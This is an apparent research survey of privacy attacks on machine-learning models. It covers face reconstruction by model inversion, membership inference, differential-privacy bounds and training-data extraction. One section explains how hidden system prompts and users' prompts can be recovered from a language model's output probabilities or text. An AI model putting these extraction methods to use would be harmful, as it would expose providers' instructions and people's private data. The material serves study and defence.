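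Rounding the scores interferes with this estimate. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded the softmax model's scores to the nearest 0.05, the black-box attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and when they rounded to the nearest 0.1, it produced no image. A model that scores 40 people equally gives each a score of 0.025, which rounds to zero. If changing one pixel leaves the rounded score at zero, every estimated slope is zero and the search cannot start.

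The researchers did not try to adapt the attack to rounding. Recovering a face from labels alone seemed impossible to them, but later attacks did it, and rounding does not hide the label.

### Limiting the search to realistic faces

Even with the weights, searching pixel by pixel for a private image fails on deep networks. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) tried it in *The Secret Revealer* on three face-recognition networks and recovered none of the faces. The networks matched the resulting images to the right people, but humans saw only meaningless patterns. A high score from the network is not enough to pick out a face, because many images that look nothing like a face also get high scores.

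Zhang and colleagues solved this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained together on public photographs. The generator *G* turns a list of numbers *z* into an image, and the discriminator *D* scores how real the image looks. The public photographs showed none of the people the attacker wanted to reconstruct. The attack then looked for the *z* that minimised

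−*D*(*G*(*z*)) − 100 ln *C*ᵧ(*G*(*z*))

where *C*ᵧ is the target model's probability for person *y*. The first term keeps the face realistic and the second makes it resemble the right person. Raising the probability from 1% to 50% reduces the second term from 461 to 69. The researchers ran 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points and kept the result with the lowest second term.

The three target networks were trained on 30,000 photographs of 1,000 celebrities from the CelebA dataset. Another classifier, trained on the same celebrities, correctly identified 28%, 44% and 46% of the reconstructions from the three networks. It correctly identified none of the images made from public data without using the target, so the likeness had to come from the target.

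An attacker who already has part of a photograph succeeds more often. When the centre of the face was covered, the attack succeeded 78–82% of the time, compared with 34% for filling in the gap from public data alone.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a model becomes more vulnerable as the private features contribute more to its predictions. A model that relies heavily on the shape of someone's face to identify them has to contain more information about that shape. By contrast, Fredrikson and colleagues had found that more accurate networks gave worse portraits. Those networks probably held the information, but pixel-by-pixel search couldn't find it.

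### Attacks with scores and with labels

Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, replaced the gradient with trial and error. Their program proposes a list *z*, sends the generated face to the target and receives a reward based on the scores:

4 ln *p* + 8 ln(*p* − *q*)

where *p* is the score for the right person and *q* is the highest score for anyone else. (This is the simplified form for the settings they used. A small positive number replaces *p* − *q* when *q* is higher.) A face with *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.3 earns −11.7, while one with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.05 earns −1.7. The program learns to propose lists that earn more. It made 40,000 attempts per person, which comes to about 40,000 queries. A later method, *PPO-MI* (2025), uses a different reinforcement-learning algorithm and claims to need fewer queries.

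Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022) reconstructed faces using only labels in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*. They reasoned that the most typical face for a name should be far from the decision boundary. The attacker starts with any generated face that gets the target's name, then tests 32 points on a sphere around its *z*. If some points get other names, the attacker moves away from them. For example, if *z* had two numbers and only the point to its right got another name, the attacker would move left. Once all 32 points get the target's name, the attacker enlarges the sphere by 30% and repeats the test.

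In a test on CelebA, the attack succeeded on 23% of the target faces when the sphere had its initial radius of 2, and on 72% of those that reached a radius of 7.4. The success rate was 80% among the 71% of targets that reached a radius of 12.6, but it fell at larger radii because the estimated direction became less accurate.

Kahla and colleagues put the number of queries needed at 10,000 to 16,000 per person. Further queries stopped helping at about that point, but an attacker can't tell when they have reached it. The attack is set to stop after 1,000 unsuccessful rounds, which would add at least 32,000 queries. Han and colleagues also object that finding the first face could take any number of queries. If the generator's faces were spread evenly over 1,000 names, it would take about 1,000 queries, but some names might almost never come up.

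### How much difference the weights made

Han and colleagues ran all these attacks against the same networks. The table gives the success rates for one type of network. It includes KED-MI, a stronger white-box attack that uses the target's weights both when training its generator and during the search. The last column repeats the CelebA test with a generator trained on FFHQ, a separate set of Flickr photographs.

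| Access and attack | CelebA | FaceScrub | PubFig83 | CelebA, using FFHQ | Queries per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, original GAN attack | 25.4% | 18.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | None |
| Weights, KED-MI | 74.1% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 42.7% | None |
| Scores, reinforcement learning | 79.3% | 47.5% | 42.0% | 43.3% | About 40,000 |
| Labels, boundary repulsion | 72.1% | 32.5% | 40.0% | 41.0% | 10,000–16,000, by its designers' estimate |

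Having the weights can't be a disadvantage, because an attacker who has them can run either black-box attack on their own computer. The higher success rates with scores therefore mean that KED-MI did not make the best use of the weights. The gap between scores and labels is also small in places. On PubFig83, the difference between 42% and 40% is one face, because the target model recognised only 50 people.

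The choice of public photographs affected the attacks' success more than the level of access did. On CelebA, switching the public photographs to FFHQ reduced the success rate of each of the three strongest attacks by at least 31 percentage points, while the best and worst of the three were only 7 points apart. A provider can't control which public photographs an attacker uses.

Success rates from different papers are not comparable. KED-MI succeeded on 62% of PubFig83 targets in Kahla and colleagues' tests but on 30% in Han and colleagues' tests, which attacked a different network. Even on the same dataset and type of network, the original GAN attack scored 46% in Zhang and colleagues' paper and 25.4% in Han and colleagues'.

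In these experiments, having the weights helped mainly because the attacker needed no queries. A black-box attacker would need 40,000 queries to reconstruct one face. At Amazon's 2016 price, those would cost $4, so price alone would not stop the attack. Reconstructing all 1,000 people in the CelebA model would take 40 million queries, which a provider is far more likely to notice.

### Do the usual tests overstate success?

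All these success rates depend on a classifier, separate from the target model, that judges whether a reconstruction shows the right person. This classifier is usually trained on the same private photographs as the target. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) found that it often accepts images that look nothing like the person.

Inversion searches for an image *x*′ that the target model *T* assigns to person *y*. If a human would not recognise *y* in it, then

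*T*(*x*′) = *y*, but human(*x*′) ≠ *y*.

This is also the definition of a Type I adversarial example, an image that changes beyond recognition while the model's answer stays the same. Adversarial images often transfer to similar networks, so they can fool the evaluation classifier too.

To test this, Ho and colleagues collected reconstructions that did not resemble their targets and gave them to three evaluation classifiers, which accepted 74–98% of them. As a control, they paired ordinary photographs of strangers with randomly chosen names, and the classifiers accepted fewer than 1% of those.

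They then used Google's Gemini 2.0 to re-score 27 combinations of attack, target model and public data. They gave Gemini each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target person and asked whether it showed the same person. The table gives five of the results. The first three target models were trained on FaceScrub and the last two on CelebA.

| Attack | Public images | Evaluation classifier | Gemini |
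|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| IF-GMI | FFHQ | 95.85% | 34.46% |
| IF-GMI | MetFaces (faces from artworks) | 72.50% | 1.56% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% |
| KED-MI | CelebA | 73.13% | 69.53% |

In the first row, the evaluation classifier accepted 94.58% of the reconstructions that Gemini rated good and 90.09% of those it rated bad, so the classifier's acceptance was almost useless for judging likeness. No attack reached 80% by Gemini's ratings.

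Gemini makes mistakes too. It recognised 93.84% of matching pairs of real photographs and wrongly matched 4.41% of pairs showing different people. The 1.56% for IF-GMI with artworks is below that false-match rate, so it is no better than chance resemblance. Gemini may also be less accurate on distorted reconstructions than on real photographs, although Ho and colleagues report that it agrees well with human judges.

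KED-MI's success rate fell by only 4 to 19 points across six tests. Unlike the original GAN attack, it searches for a region of high-scoring faces rather than a single point, which may help it avoid adversarial images. Kahla and colleagues' label-only attack also searches for a region, so its results may be inflated less than most, but they were measured with the same kind of evaluation classifier.

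*DiffMI* (2025), which attacks face-recognition systems with a diffusion model, defends testing the reconstructed images on recognition models not used in the attack. It argues that a match across several systems is evidence of a real privacy breach, because the attacker could use the image to impersonate the person. This is a good test for impersonation, which only requires fooling the system. A match is weaker evidence that the attacker has learned what the person looks like, because adversarial images can also transfer between systems.

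### A training photograph or a typical face?

A reconstructed face is not a copy of a training photograph, even when it is recognisable. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, the line-up photographs of the target had not been used for training, so the workers were recognising a person rather than a particular picture. Kahla and colleagues aim for a "representative point" of the class and look for it near the centre. Han and colleagues' program can produce more varied faces for the same name, but it succeeds less often.

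Whether a typical image harms anyone depends on the class. If the class is one person, the typical image shows that person's face. Zhang and colleagues also attacked a network that sorted chest X-rays by disease, with a success rate of 71%, but an X-ray typical of a disease need not resemble any patient's. Language models differ because they can reproduce memorised training text word for word.

### Defences and ways around them

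Withholding a model's confidence scores stops attacks that depend on them, but in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (2022), Ye, Zhu and colleagues approximated the scores. They used the target model's error rate to estimate how far records typically lie from the decision boundary, then converted that distance into confidence scores. Finally, they trained a network with these scores to reconstruct the inputs.

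*Unstoppable Attack* (2023) uses one diffusion model to reconstruct many people instead of searching for each person separately. The attacker has the target model label a collection of public photographs, then trains the diffusion model to generate an image from a label. Given random noise and a person's name, the diffusion model produces a face with no further queries. Labelling 30,000 photographs takes 30,000 queries, however many people the attacker wants to reconstruct. The attacker can send these ordinary photographs in any order, so this attack is probably harder for a provider to spot than a search that sends many similar faces.

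Other defences change how the provider trains the model, so they also apply when the attacker has the weights. MID adds a training penalty when the model's outputs carry too much information about its inputs. BiDO similarly limits the input information in the intermediate layers while preserving what is needed to predict the label. Other methods use transfer learning, alter the training labels or change the network's architecture.

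It is hard to say how well these work, because researchers have mostly measured them with the evaluation classifier that Ho and colleagues found unreliable. In one of their comparisons, the MaxViT architecture appeared 12 points safer than ResNet18 using that classifier but 2 points less safe using Gemini.

Differential privacy offered little protection when Zhang and colleagues tested it on a model of handwritten digits. Even with a very strict privacy setting (ε = 0.1), their attack reconstructed images better than a method that filled them in from public data. Tightening the setting sometimes made the attack more successful. Inversion recovers features that many records of a class share, which differential privacy does not hide because it protects single records. Preventing the model from learning details specific to single images may even help it learn those shared features.

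Changing the order of the questions was enough to protect the decision tree trained on the steak survey. When Fredrikson and colleagues put the question about cheating at the top, the white-box attack was only 1% more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. The tree itself was also most accurate with the question there, but this was one small dataset.

### Recovering a hidden prompt

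For language models, "inversion" often means recovering a prompt that the attacker can't see, such as another user's question or a system prompt (the instructions that a company places before every conversation). The prompt is supplied when the model is used, so it isn't stored in the weights. An attacker who has the weights can still use them to prepare, by running the model on any number of known prompts and training a second model to infer the prompts from the outputs.

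*Language Model Inversion* (2023) often recovered hidden prompts from a model's next-token probabilities. Even the probabilities of very unlikely tokens depend on the whole prompt. Suppose a hidden prompt about Paris raises the probability of "Seine" from one in a million to one in 10,000. An attacker who receives all the probabilities can see this immediately, but one who receives only text would have to sample about 10,000 answers to see the word once. The paper also found that enough queries could reveal the probabilities even when a service returns only the top probabilities, probabilities for tokens the customer names, or sampled text.

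*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* uses the probabilities from several successive tokens, instead of one, to reconstruct a prompt. This would normally be too much data, but each token's logits depend only on the hidden state, which contains far fewer numbers, so the attacker can compress them without losing information. For LLaMA-7B, sixteen tokens take about 65,000 numbers instead of 512,000. The method exactly recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many prompts as earlier methods, and in one test the share rose from 17% to 60%. System prompts were harder to recover.

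If the API withholds logprobs but still accepts logit bias, this attack needs more queries. For a model with *h* = 4,096, each list of logits then takes roughly 15,000 queries, so sixteen tokens take about 240,000. If the provider also blocks logit bias, the attacker has only the text to work with.

Recent methods, including the one in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025), assume that an attacker trying to recover another user's prompt sees only one output. An attacker trying to recover a system prompt can ask many questions and combine the answers. Limiting queries therefore protects system prompts more than it protects a user whose answer has already leaked.

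*PTP* (2026) trains a model to generate text backwards, predicting each token from the ones after it. The attacker collects text by querying the target model, trains the backward model on that text in reverse, and then fine-tunes it on pairs of prompts and responses. Given a new response, the backward model writes a prompt that could have produced it.

Different prompts can lead to the same response, as when "What is the capital of France?" and "Name France's capital" both produce "Paris". *PTP* counts an inversion as successful if it finds any prompt that could have produced the response. A paraphrase is enough to reveal a company's instructions or the subject of someone's question, but not a password or account number that the response never reflected.

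## Do the weights reveal who was in the training data better than queries do?

In theory, an attacker with a model's weights is better at membership inference than one who sees only the model's scores. In experiments, the weights have often added little, and one of the clearest improvements was for an attacker who already knew every other training record.

### Judging a record by its loss

The simplest attack, described in *MIST* (Li, Li and Ribeiro, 2023), classifies a record as training data if the model's loss on it is below the average for the training data. This is a poor test because the loss also depends on how hard the record is to classify. A model may assign a probability of 99% to the correct label for a clear photograph of a cat that it never trained on, which is a loss of 0.01. The probability may be only 40%, a loss of 0.92, for an odd photograph that was in the training data.

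A better attack estimates what the loss on that particular record ought to be. The attacker collects data similar to the training data and trains models of their own, some with the record and some without. Researchers call these shadow models or reference models. In the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, the attacker then calculates

Λ = *p*(*ℓ* | trained with the record) / *p*(*ℓ* | trained without it)

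where *ℓ* is the target model's loss on the record. Suppose the losses average 0.5 in the reference models that trained on the record and 1.1 in the others, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the target's loss is 0.6, the ratio is about 20, which is strong evidence of membership. For the cat photograph the two groups would have almost the same losses, so the ratio would be close to 1 and the attacker would learn nothing.

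*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) reports that LiRA needs 32 to 256 reference models but fewer than 100 queries per record. Training those models is almost all of the work, so a query limit would hardly hinder someone who wants to check a few records. The attacker also needs data that closely resembles the target's, or false alarms become common.

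LiRA needs the model's confidence scores. An attacker who sees only labels can instead alter a record until the model's predicted label changes, and measure how large the alteration had to be. Training tends to push the records it uses away from the decision boundary, so needing a large alteration suggests that the record was in the training data.

### Counting false alarms

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that an attack identifies. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Non-members usually far outnumber members, so a modest false-positive rate can bury the correct answers. If a fraction *p* of the records the attacker tests are members, the share of flagged records that really are members is

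precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR).

Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 records, of which 1,000 are members. An attack with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% flags 600 members and 3,600 non-members, so only 14% of the records it flags are members. An attack with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 50 members and 9 non-members, so 85% of the records it flags are members. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, the first attack would look better, with 60% of its answers correct compared with 52% for the second.

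Jebreel and colleagues recalculated published results this way. One early shadow-model attack on an image classifier had 97% precision when half the records were members, but only 78% when a tenth were.

Many papers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. An attack with a mediocre AUC can still identify a few people with near certainty, so the TPR at an FPR of 1% or 0.1% is a better measure of the harm.

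### The argument that the loss is enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that the weights add nothing to what the loss reveals. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different sets of weights. They assumed that the probability of ending up with weights *w* is

*P*(*w*) ∝ exp(−(*ℓ*(*w*, *z*₁) + … + *ℓ*(*w*, *z*ₙ)) / *T*)

where *ℓ*(*w*, *z*ᵢ) is the loss on training record *i* and *T*, the temperature, sets how random the training is. Under this assumption, any two sets of weights with the same total loss are equally likely.

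Adding a record *z* to the training data multiplies the right-hand side by exp(−*ℓ*(*w*, *z*)/*T*). After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, the evidence for membership is

ln(*P*(*w* | *z* in) / *P*(*w* | *z* out)) = (*τ* − *ℓ*(*w*, *z*)) / *T*

where *τ* is the typical loss on *z* for models that did not train on it. The weights affect this formula only through the loss on *z*. If *τ* is 1.1, the loss is 0.6 and *T* is 0.5, the result is 1, which raises a 50% suspicion to 73%. An attacker who can read the probability of the correct answer can therefore do as well as one who has every weight.

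The theorem assumes that black-box queries return scores, so it doesn't apply to a service that returns only labels. Nobody can calculate *τ* exactly, so the attacker has to estimate it, for instance with reference models, whether or not they have the weights.

### Why ordinary training breaks the assumption

*Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) accepts the derivation but rejects the assumption. The formula for *P*(*w*) describes a training method that takes ever smaller steps and adds carefully designed random noise. Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes substantial steps, each based on a small random batch of records. The weights keep moving around the point of lowest loss in a way that depends on the shape of the loss there, so two sets of weights with the same total loss need not be equally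 likely.

Suri and colleagues worked out the probabilities for SGD and found that the best test also needs gradients, which an attacker can calculate only with the weights. To see what the gradients add, suppose a model has a single weight *w* and its loss on a record *z* is (*w* − *z*)²/2, so the gradient is *w* − *z*. Training stops when the gradients add up to zero, which makes *w* the average of the records. The attacker knows that the training data included 1, 2 and 3, and wants to know whether it also included 6.

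If *w* is 3, the gradients for the known records are 2, 1 and 0, which add up to 3. Some other record must have cancelled that sum, and the gradient for 6 is exactly −3. If *w* is 2, the gradients for the known records are 1, 0 and −1, which already add up to 0, so 6 was not in the data. The loss would also give the answer when there is only one weight. But in a model with thousands of weights, the gradient has an entry for every weight, while the loss is still a single number.

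The attack on real networks also uses the Hessian, a table of how fast the gradient for each weight changes as each of the other weights changes. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse of the Hessian estimates how far the record would move the weights. Let *u* be this movement for the record in question, *v* the average movement for the rest of the training data, and *n* the number of records. Apart from the loss itself and some small corrections, the inverse-Hessian attack looks for records with a low value of

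|*u*|²/*n* + 2*u*·*v*.

If the record was in the training data, the rest of the data must balance it, so *v* is about −*u*/*n* and the expression is about −|*u*|²/*n*. If the record was not in the training data, *v* is about zero and the expression is about +|*u*|²/*n*.

The attack needs both terms. On a small version of a shopping dataset, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the first term alone identified 1.04% of members, no better than guessing, and the second alone identified 2.63%. Together they identified 17.61%, and adding the loss to complete the score raised this to 20.09%.

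### How much the inverse-Hessian attack gained

In their main tests, Suri and colleagues attacked small models that sorted 600-feature shopping records into 100 classes, distinguished odd digits from even ones, and classified pictures of clothing. The table shows the share of members each attack identified.

| Attack | Access | Shopping, 1% FPR | Shopping, 0.1% FPR | Digits, 1% FPR | Clothing, 1% FPR |
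|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | Scores | 0.97% | 0.00% | 0.97% | 1.00% |
| LiRA, with 127 reference models | Scores | 4.70% | 0.98% | 2.77% | 2.98% |
| Inverse Hessian | Weights | 13.69% | 7.52% | 2.61% | 4.06% |

The inverse-Hessian attack was far better than LiRA on the shopping records, slightly better on clothing and slightly worse on digits. It also needed no reference models.

However, the attack requires the attacker to know every training record except the one in question. When Suri and colleagues relaxed this requirement, it performed much worse. They present it as a way for developers to check their own models and do not claim that it works better for outsiders.

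The inverse-Hessian attack's full knowledge of the other records might also explain its gain. To check, Suri and colleagues gave two black-box attacks the same knowledge. These reached AUCs of 0.737 and 0.633 on the smaller shopping dataset, compared with 0.791 for the inverse-Hessian attack. The comparison favours the weights but isn't conclusive, because both black-box attacks used only reference models trained without the record being tested. Ordinary LiRA also uses models trained with that record, and it reached 0.767 with less knowledge of the other records. An attack that combined LiRA's two groups of models with full knowledge of the other records might have matched the inverse-Hessian attack.

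The size of the Hessian is another obstacle. The shopping model had roughly 22,000 weights, so its Hessian had about 500 million entries. For a language model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Approximate methods avoid writing out the full Hessian and performed almost as well in the tests, but they take appreciable time for every record.

### Other attacks that use the weights

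Membership inference attacks have relied on the weights since at least 2019, when Nasr and colleagues published one that uses a neural network's inner workings. Suri and colleagues list it among the results that convinced researchers that having the weights gives attackers almost no advantage, and note that LiRA outperforms it. In Suri and colleagues' test on shopping data, another white-box attack, which estimates how much a record influences the model's loss on that record, did no better than a simple loss threshold.

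Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBoost*, found the same weakness in four earlier white-box attacks on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each attack identified 0.76% to 1.28% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, on all four types of network tested.

Their own attack starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until the network's internal values resemble those for the photograph being tested. It then tests the new image's gradients instead of the photograph's. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 20.15% of CIFAR-10 members in AlexNet and 11.80% in a small vision transformer, but only 2.24% in DenseNet and 0.95% in ResNet-18.

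Taub and colleagues did not compare their attack with LiRA or any other black-box method, so these figures do not show that weights reveal membership better than queries do. In the figures that Jebreel and colleagues collected, LiRA identified 2.2% of CIFAR-10 members at an FPR of 0.001%. Taub and colleagues' attack identified about 2–3% of members on its two best networks, at an FPR a hundred times higher. The comparison is rough because the networks differed, but it gives no sign that the weights offer a large advantage. Taub and colleagues also chose their settings using 2,000 known members of each target's training data, which a real attacker might not have.

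### Membership inference on language models

For a language model, even a single reference model can be too expensive to train, so most attacks use only the target's own probabilities. Wu and Cao describe one called Min-K%, which needs token probabilities but not the weights. It averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a passage. Suppose the two least likely tokens in a ten-token sentence have probabilities of 1% and 2%. Their average log-probability is −4.3. If the model had trained on the sentence, it might give them 20% and 30%, for an average of −1.4. The attacker sets a threshold between such values to judge whether a passage was in the training data.

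Reported AUCs for several of these attacks are about 0.8. The tests often took members from before the model's training cut-off and non-members from after it, so an attack could succeed by recognising newer text. In controlled tests, many attacks did barely better than guessing.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether the attacks were too weak or the task too hard. They trained more than 4,000 language models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, on random halves of the same collection of web text so that members and non-members did not differ by date. They then ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each target.

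When the models trained on each passage once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise or fall steadily with model size. The largest model's AUC was 0.553. More reference models would not have helped much, since doubling the number from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

Repetition mattered more. Training on half the data twice, instead of all of it once, raised the AUC for a model with 44 million weights from 0.620 to 0.744. After ten passes through the data, a model with 140 million weights reached 0.797. However, repetition sometimes lowered the TPR at very low false-positive rates. Passages that were long or came late in training were the easiest to identify.

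Retraining a model with the same data in a different order could change whether LiRA classified a passage as a member of the training data. Membership also poorly predicted what a model would reproduce. Of the 1,000 passages with the highest LiRA scores for one model, 713 were members, but extracting even the easiest of those with 90% confidence would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what weaker attacks that need less compute could achieve. LiRA uses only the loss, so the limit may not apply to attacks that use gradients. The inverse-Hessian results are a reason to be cautious about extending the limit to those attacks, though they come from small models very different from the ones Hayes and colleagues tested.

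For now, the main benefit of having a language model's weights is that the attacker can calculate exact token probabilities. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) notes that outsiders rarely have the weights of commercial models, and that many commercial APIs don't return even scores. Two recent attacks are designed to need neither. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) looks for overlapping word sequences in text the model generates. It claims to match or beat the best white-box attacks, but common attacks on language models use probabilities rather than the weights themselves, so the comparison may not cover everything the weights could reveal.

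*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) samples many continuations of a passage and counts how often each word appears, giving partial credit for words with similar meanings. It combines these estimates into a probability for the whole passage. An attacker with access to token scores could get this probability from a single run of the model. The method reportedly works on recent proprietary models. One of its three benchmarks, WikiMIA, separates members from non-members by date, so part of the method's success may come from recognising newer text.

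### Protection that does not depend on access

Differential privacy limits every membership attack in the same way, whatever the attacker can see. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of training data that differ by one record. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

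A small ε means that adding or removing one record barely changes which models are likely to result. The term δ allows for a tiny probability that the limit fails.

To apply this to membership inference, let *S* contain every model for which the attack would answer "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of getting such a model is the attack's TPR. If it was not, the probability is the FPR. Therefore

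TPR ≤ *e*^ε × FPR + δ.

The guarantee holds whether the attack uses weights, scores or labels, because all three come from the same trained model. It also holds for any number of queries.

At ε = 1 and an FPR of 1%, the attack can identify at most 2.7% of members if δ is negligible. At ε = 8, the right-hand side is 2,981 × 1%, or nearly 30, which sets no limit because the TPR can't exceed 1. Applying the definition with the two datasets swapped gives a second limit, TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − FPR − δ)/*e*^ε. The table shows whichever limit is lower.

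| ε | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, the guarantee rules out almost nothing at FPRs above about 0.03%. Attacks on such a model may still fail. Li and colleagues point out that even noise too weak for a meaningful guarantee can make known attacks less successful, though a better attack might overcome it.

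### What the guarantee costs

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing SGD. They limit the size of each record's gradient, so that no record has a large effect, and add random noise to the total. Li and colleagues say that a guarantee with ε below 5 requires a lot of noise, which makes the model less accurate. Larger batches help, because the same amount of noise matters less when it is spread over more records.

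Google used this method for VaultGemma, an open language model with 1 billion weights. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens. By the formula above, no attack on a single sequence can have a TPR over 7.4% at an FPR of 1%, even though anyone can download the weights. Google detected no memorised passages.

The guarantee is weaker for text that appears more than once. *VaultGemma* (2025) counts each copy of a repeated sequence separately, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times. Protecting *k* copies at once multiplies ε by *k*, so a sequence that appears four times has a guarantee of only ε = 8, which is close to no guarantee. A fact repeated across many websites has even less protection.

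The table compares VaultGemma's accuracy with that of Gemma 3, which is the same size but was trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights.

| Model | ARC-E (science questions) | HellaSwag (sentence completion) | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.78% | 39.09% | 11.24% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.34% | 61.04% | 39.75% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.10% | 47.91% | 6.00% |

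The largest loss was in general knowledge, where VaultGemma answered fewer than a third as many questions correctly as Gemma 3. Differential privacy is especially likely to hurt performance on this kind of task, because a rare fact may appear in only a few training records. But VaultGemma also used an older architecture and training recipe than Gemma 3, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap.

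*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of what VaultGemma and Gemma 3 wrote was factually correct. The averages were 43.2% and 51.9%, respectively, on AI topics, and 39.5% and 50.4% on science.

### Is the protection worth it?

Jebreel and colleagues think membership inference is too weak a threat to justify this loss of accuracy. They reviewed 13 black-box attacks on classifiers, covering 61 combinations of attack and dataset. To count as a real threat, an attack had to work on a model that did not overfit (fit its training data much better than new data) and that was nearly as accurate as the best available. When only a tenth of the records tested were in the training data, at least 95% of the records the attack flagged had to be in it. The attack also had to need only resources that an attacker could reasonably have. Sixteen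 of the 61 combinations met the 95% requirement, but no attack met all four conditions.

They also argue that membership rarely reveals a person's private details. If a dataset leaves some people out, a record that seems to match someone might belong to another person. If the dataset includes everyone, membership is already public.

Many of the failures result from how researchers set up their tests and do not show that an attack would fail on a better model. For 24 of the 61 combinations, the original papers did not report enough to judge overfitting. One attack on a digit classifier met every condition except the one on computation, because it needed 50 extra models, but digit classifiers take little compute to train. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that the argument about private details does not apply to a dataset in which everyone has the same sensitive condition, such as HIV. Their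 review does not cover language models or white-box attacks.

### Auditing with and without the weights

A developer can audit a model's privacy by running membership attacks on it. Rearranging the limit on the TPR gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If an attack does better than a claimed ε allows, the claim is false, perhaps because of a programming error. The claim may still be false if none of the attacks tried does better, because a stronger one might exist.

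Suri and colleagues' results show how much the auditor's access can matter, although they trained their models without differential privacy. On the shopping records, at an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA's TPR of 0.98% implies that ε is at least 2.3, while the inverse-Hessian attack's TPR of 7.52% implies that it is at least 4.3. Ignoring sampling error, an auditor with only the scores could have accepted a false claim of ε = 3 that an auditor with the weights would have rejected.

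The inverse-Hessian attack needs all the other training records, which a developer auditing its own model has. The definition of differential privacy already allows for an attacker who knows those records. The developer can also tune an attack on known members, as Taub and colleagues did. But the attack that used the weights did not always produce the stronger result. On the digits, LiRA implied an ε of at least 1.8 and the inverse-Hessian attack only 1.6, so an auditor with the weights should run both.

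## How much memorised text comes out of open-weight models and of models behind an API?

A language model has memorised a passage if its weights hold enough information to reproduce it. Some memorised text never appears in any answer, so the amount researchers extract is a lower limit on what a model has memorised.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) call a passage discoverably memorised if the model completes it when prompted with the text that precedes it in the training data. They call it extractably memorised if someone without the training data can find a prompt that makes the model produce it. A copyright owner who has the book can test for discoverable memorisation. Someone looking for a stranger's private email doesn't have the text before it, so they can get the email only if it is extractably memorised.

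### The chance of seeing a passage

The usual test splits a 100-token passage in half. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix, and checks whether it reproduces the other 50 (about 38 words) exactly. In most studies the model always picks its most likely next token, so each passage has a single yes-or-no result.

Always picking the model's most likely next token can miss memorised text. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. The model ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row, then ranked it second, so picking the top token at that point led the model away from the passage. When it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, it produced all 50 tokens correctly 16.2% of the time.

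Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability *p* that the model continues the prefix with the exact passage. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

*p* = Πₜ *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₍<ₜ₎)

where *x*ₜ is token *t* of the continuation and *x*₍<ₜ₎ is all the text before it. Even if the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, *p* is only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Ordinary text that the model has not memorised has a far lower *p*.

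As with repeated attempts at a problem in reinforcement learning, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so reaching a confidence *c* takes *n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*) attempts. For a passage with *p* = 0.001:

| Attempts | Chance of seeing the passage at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 2,995 | 95% |
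| 4,603 | 99% |

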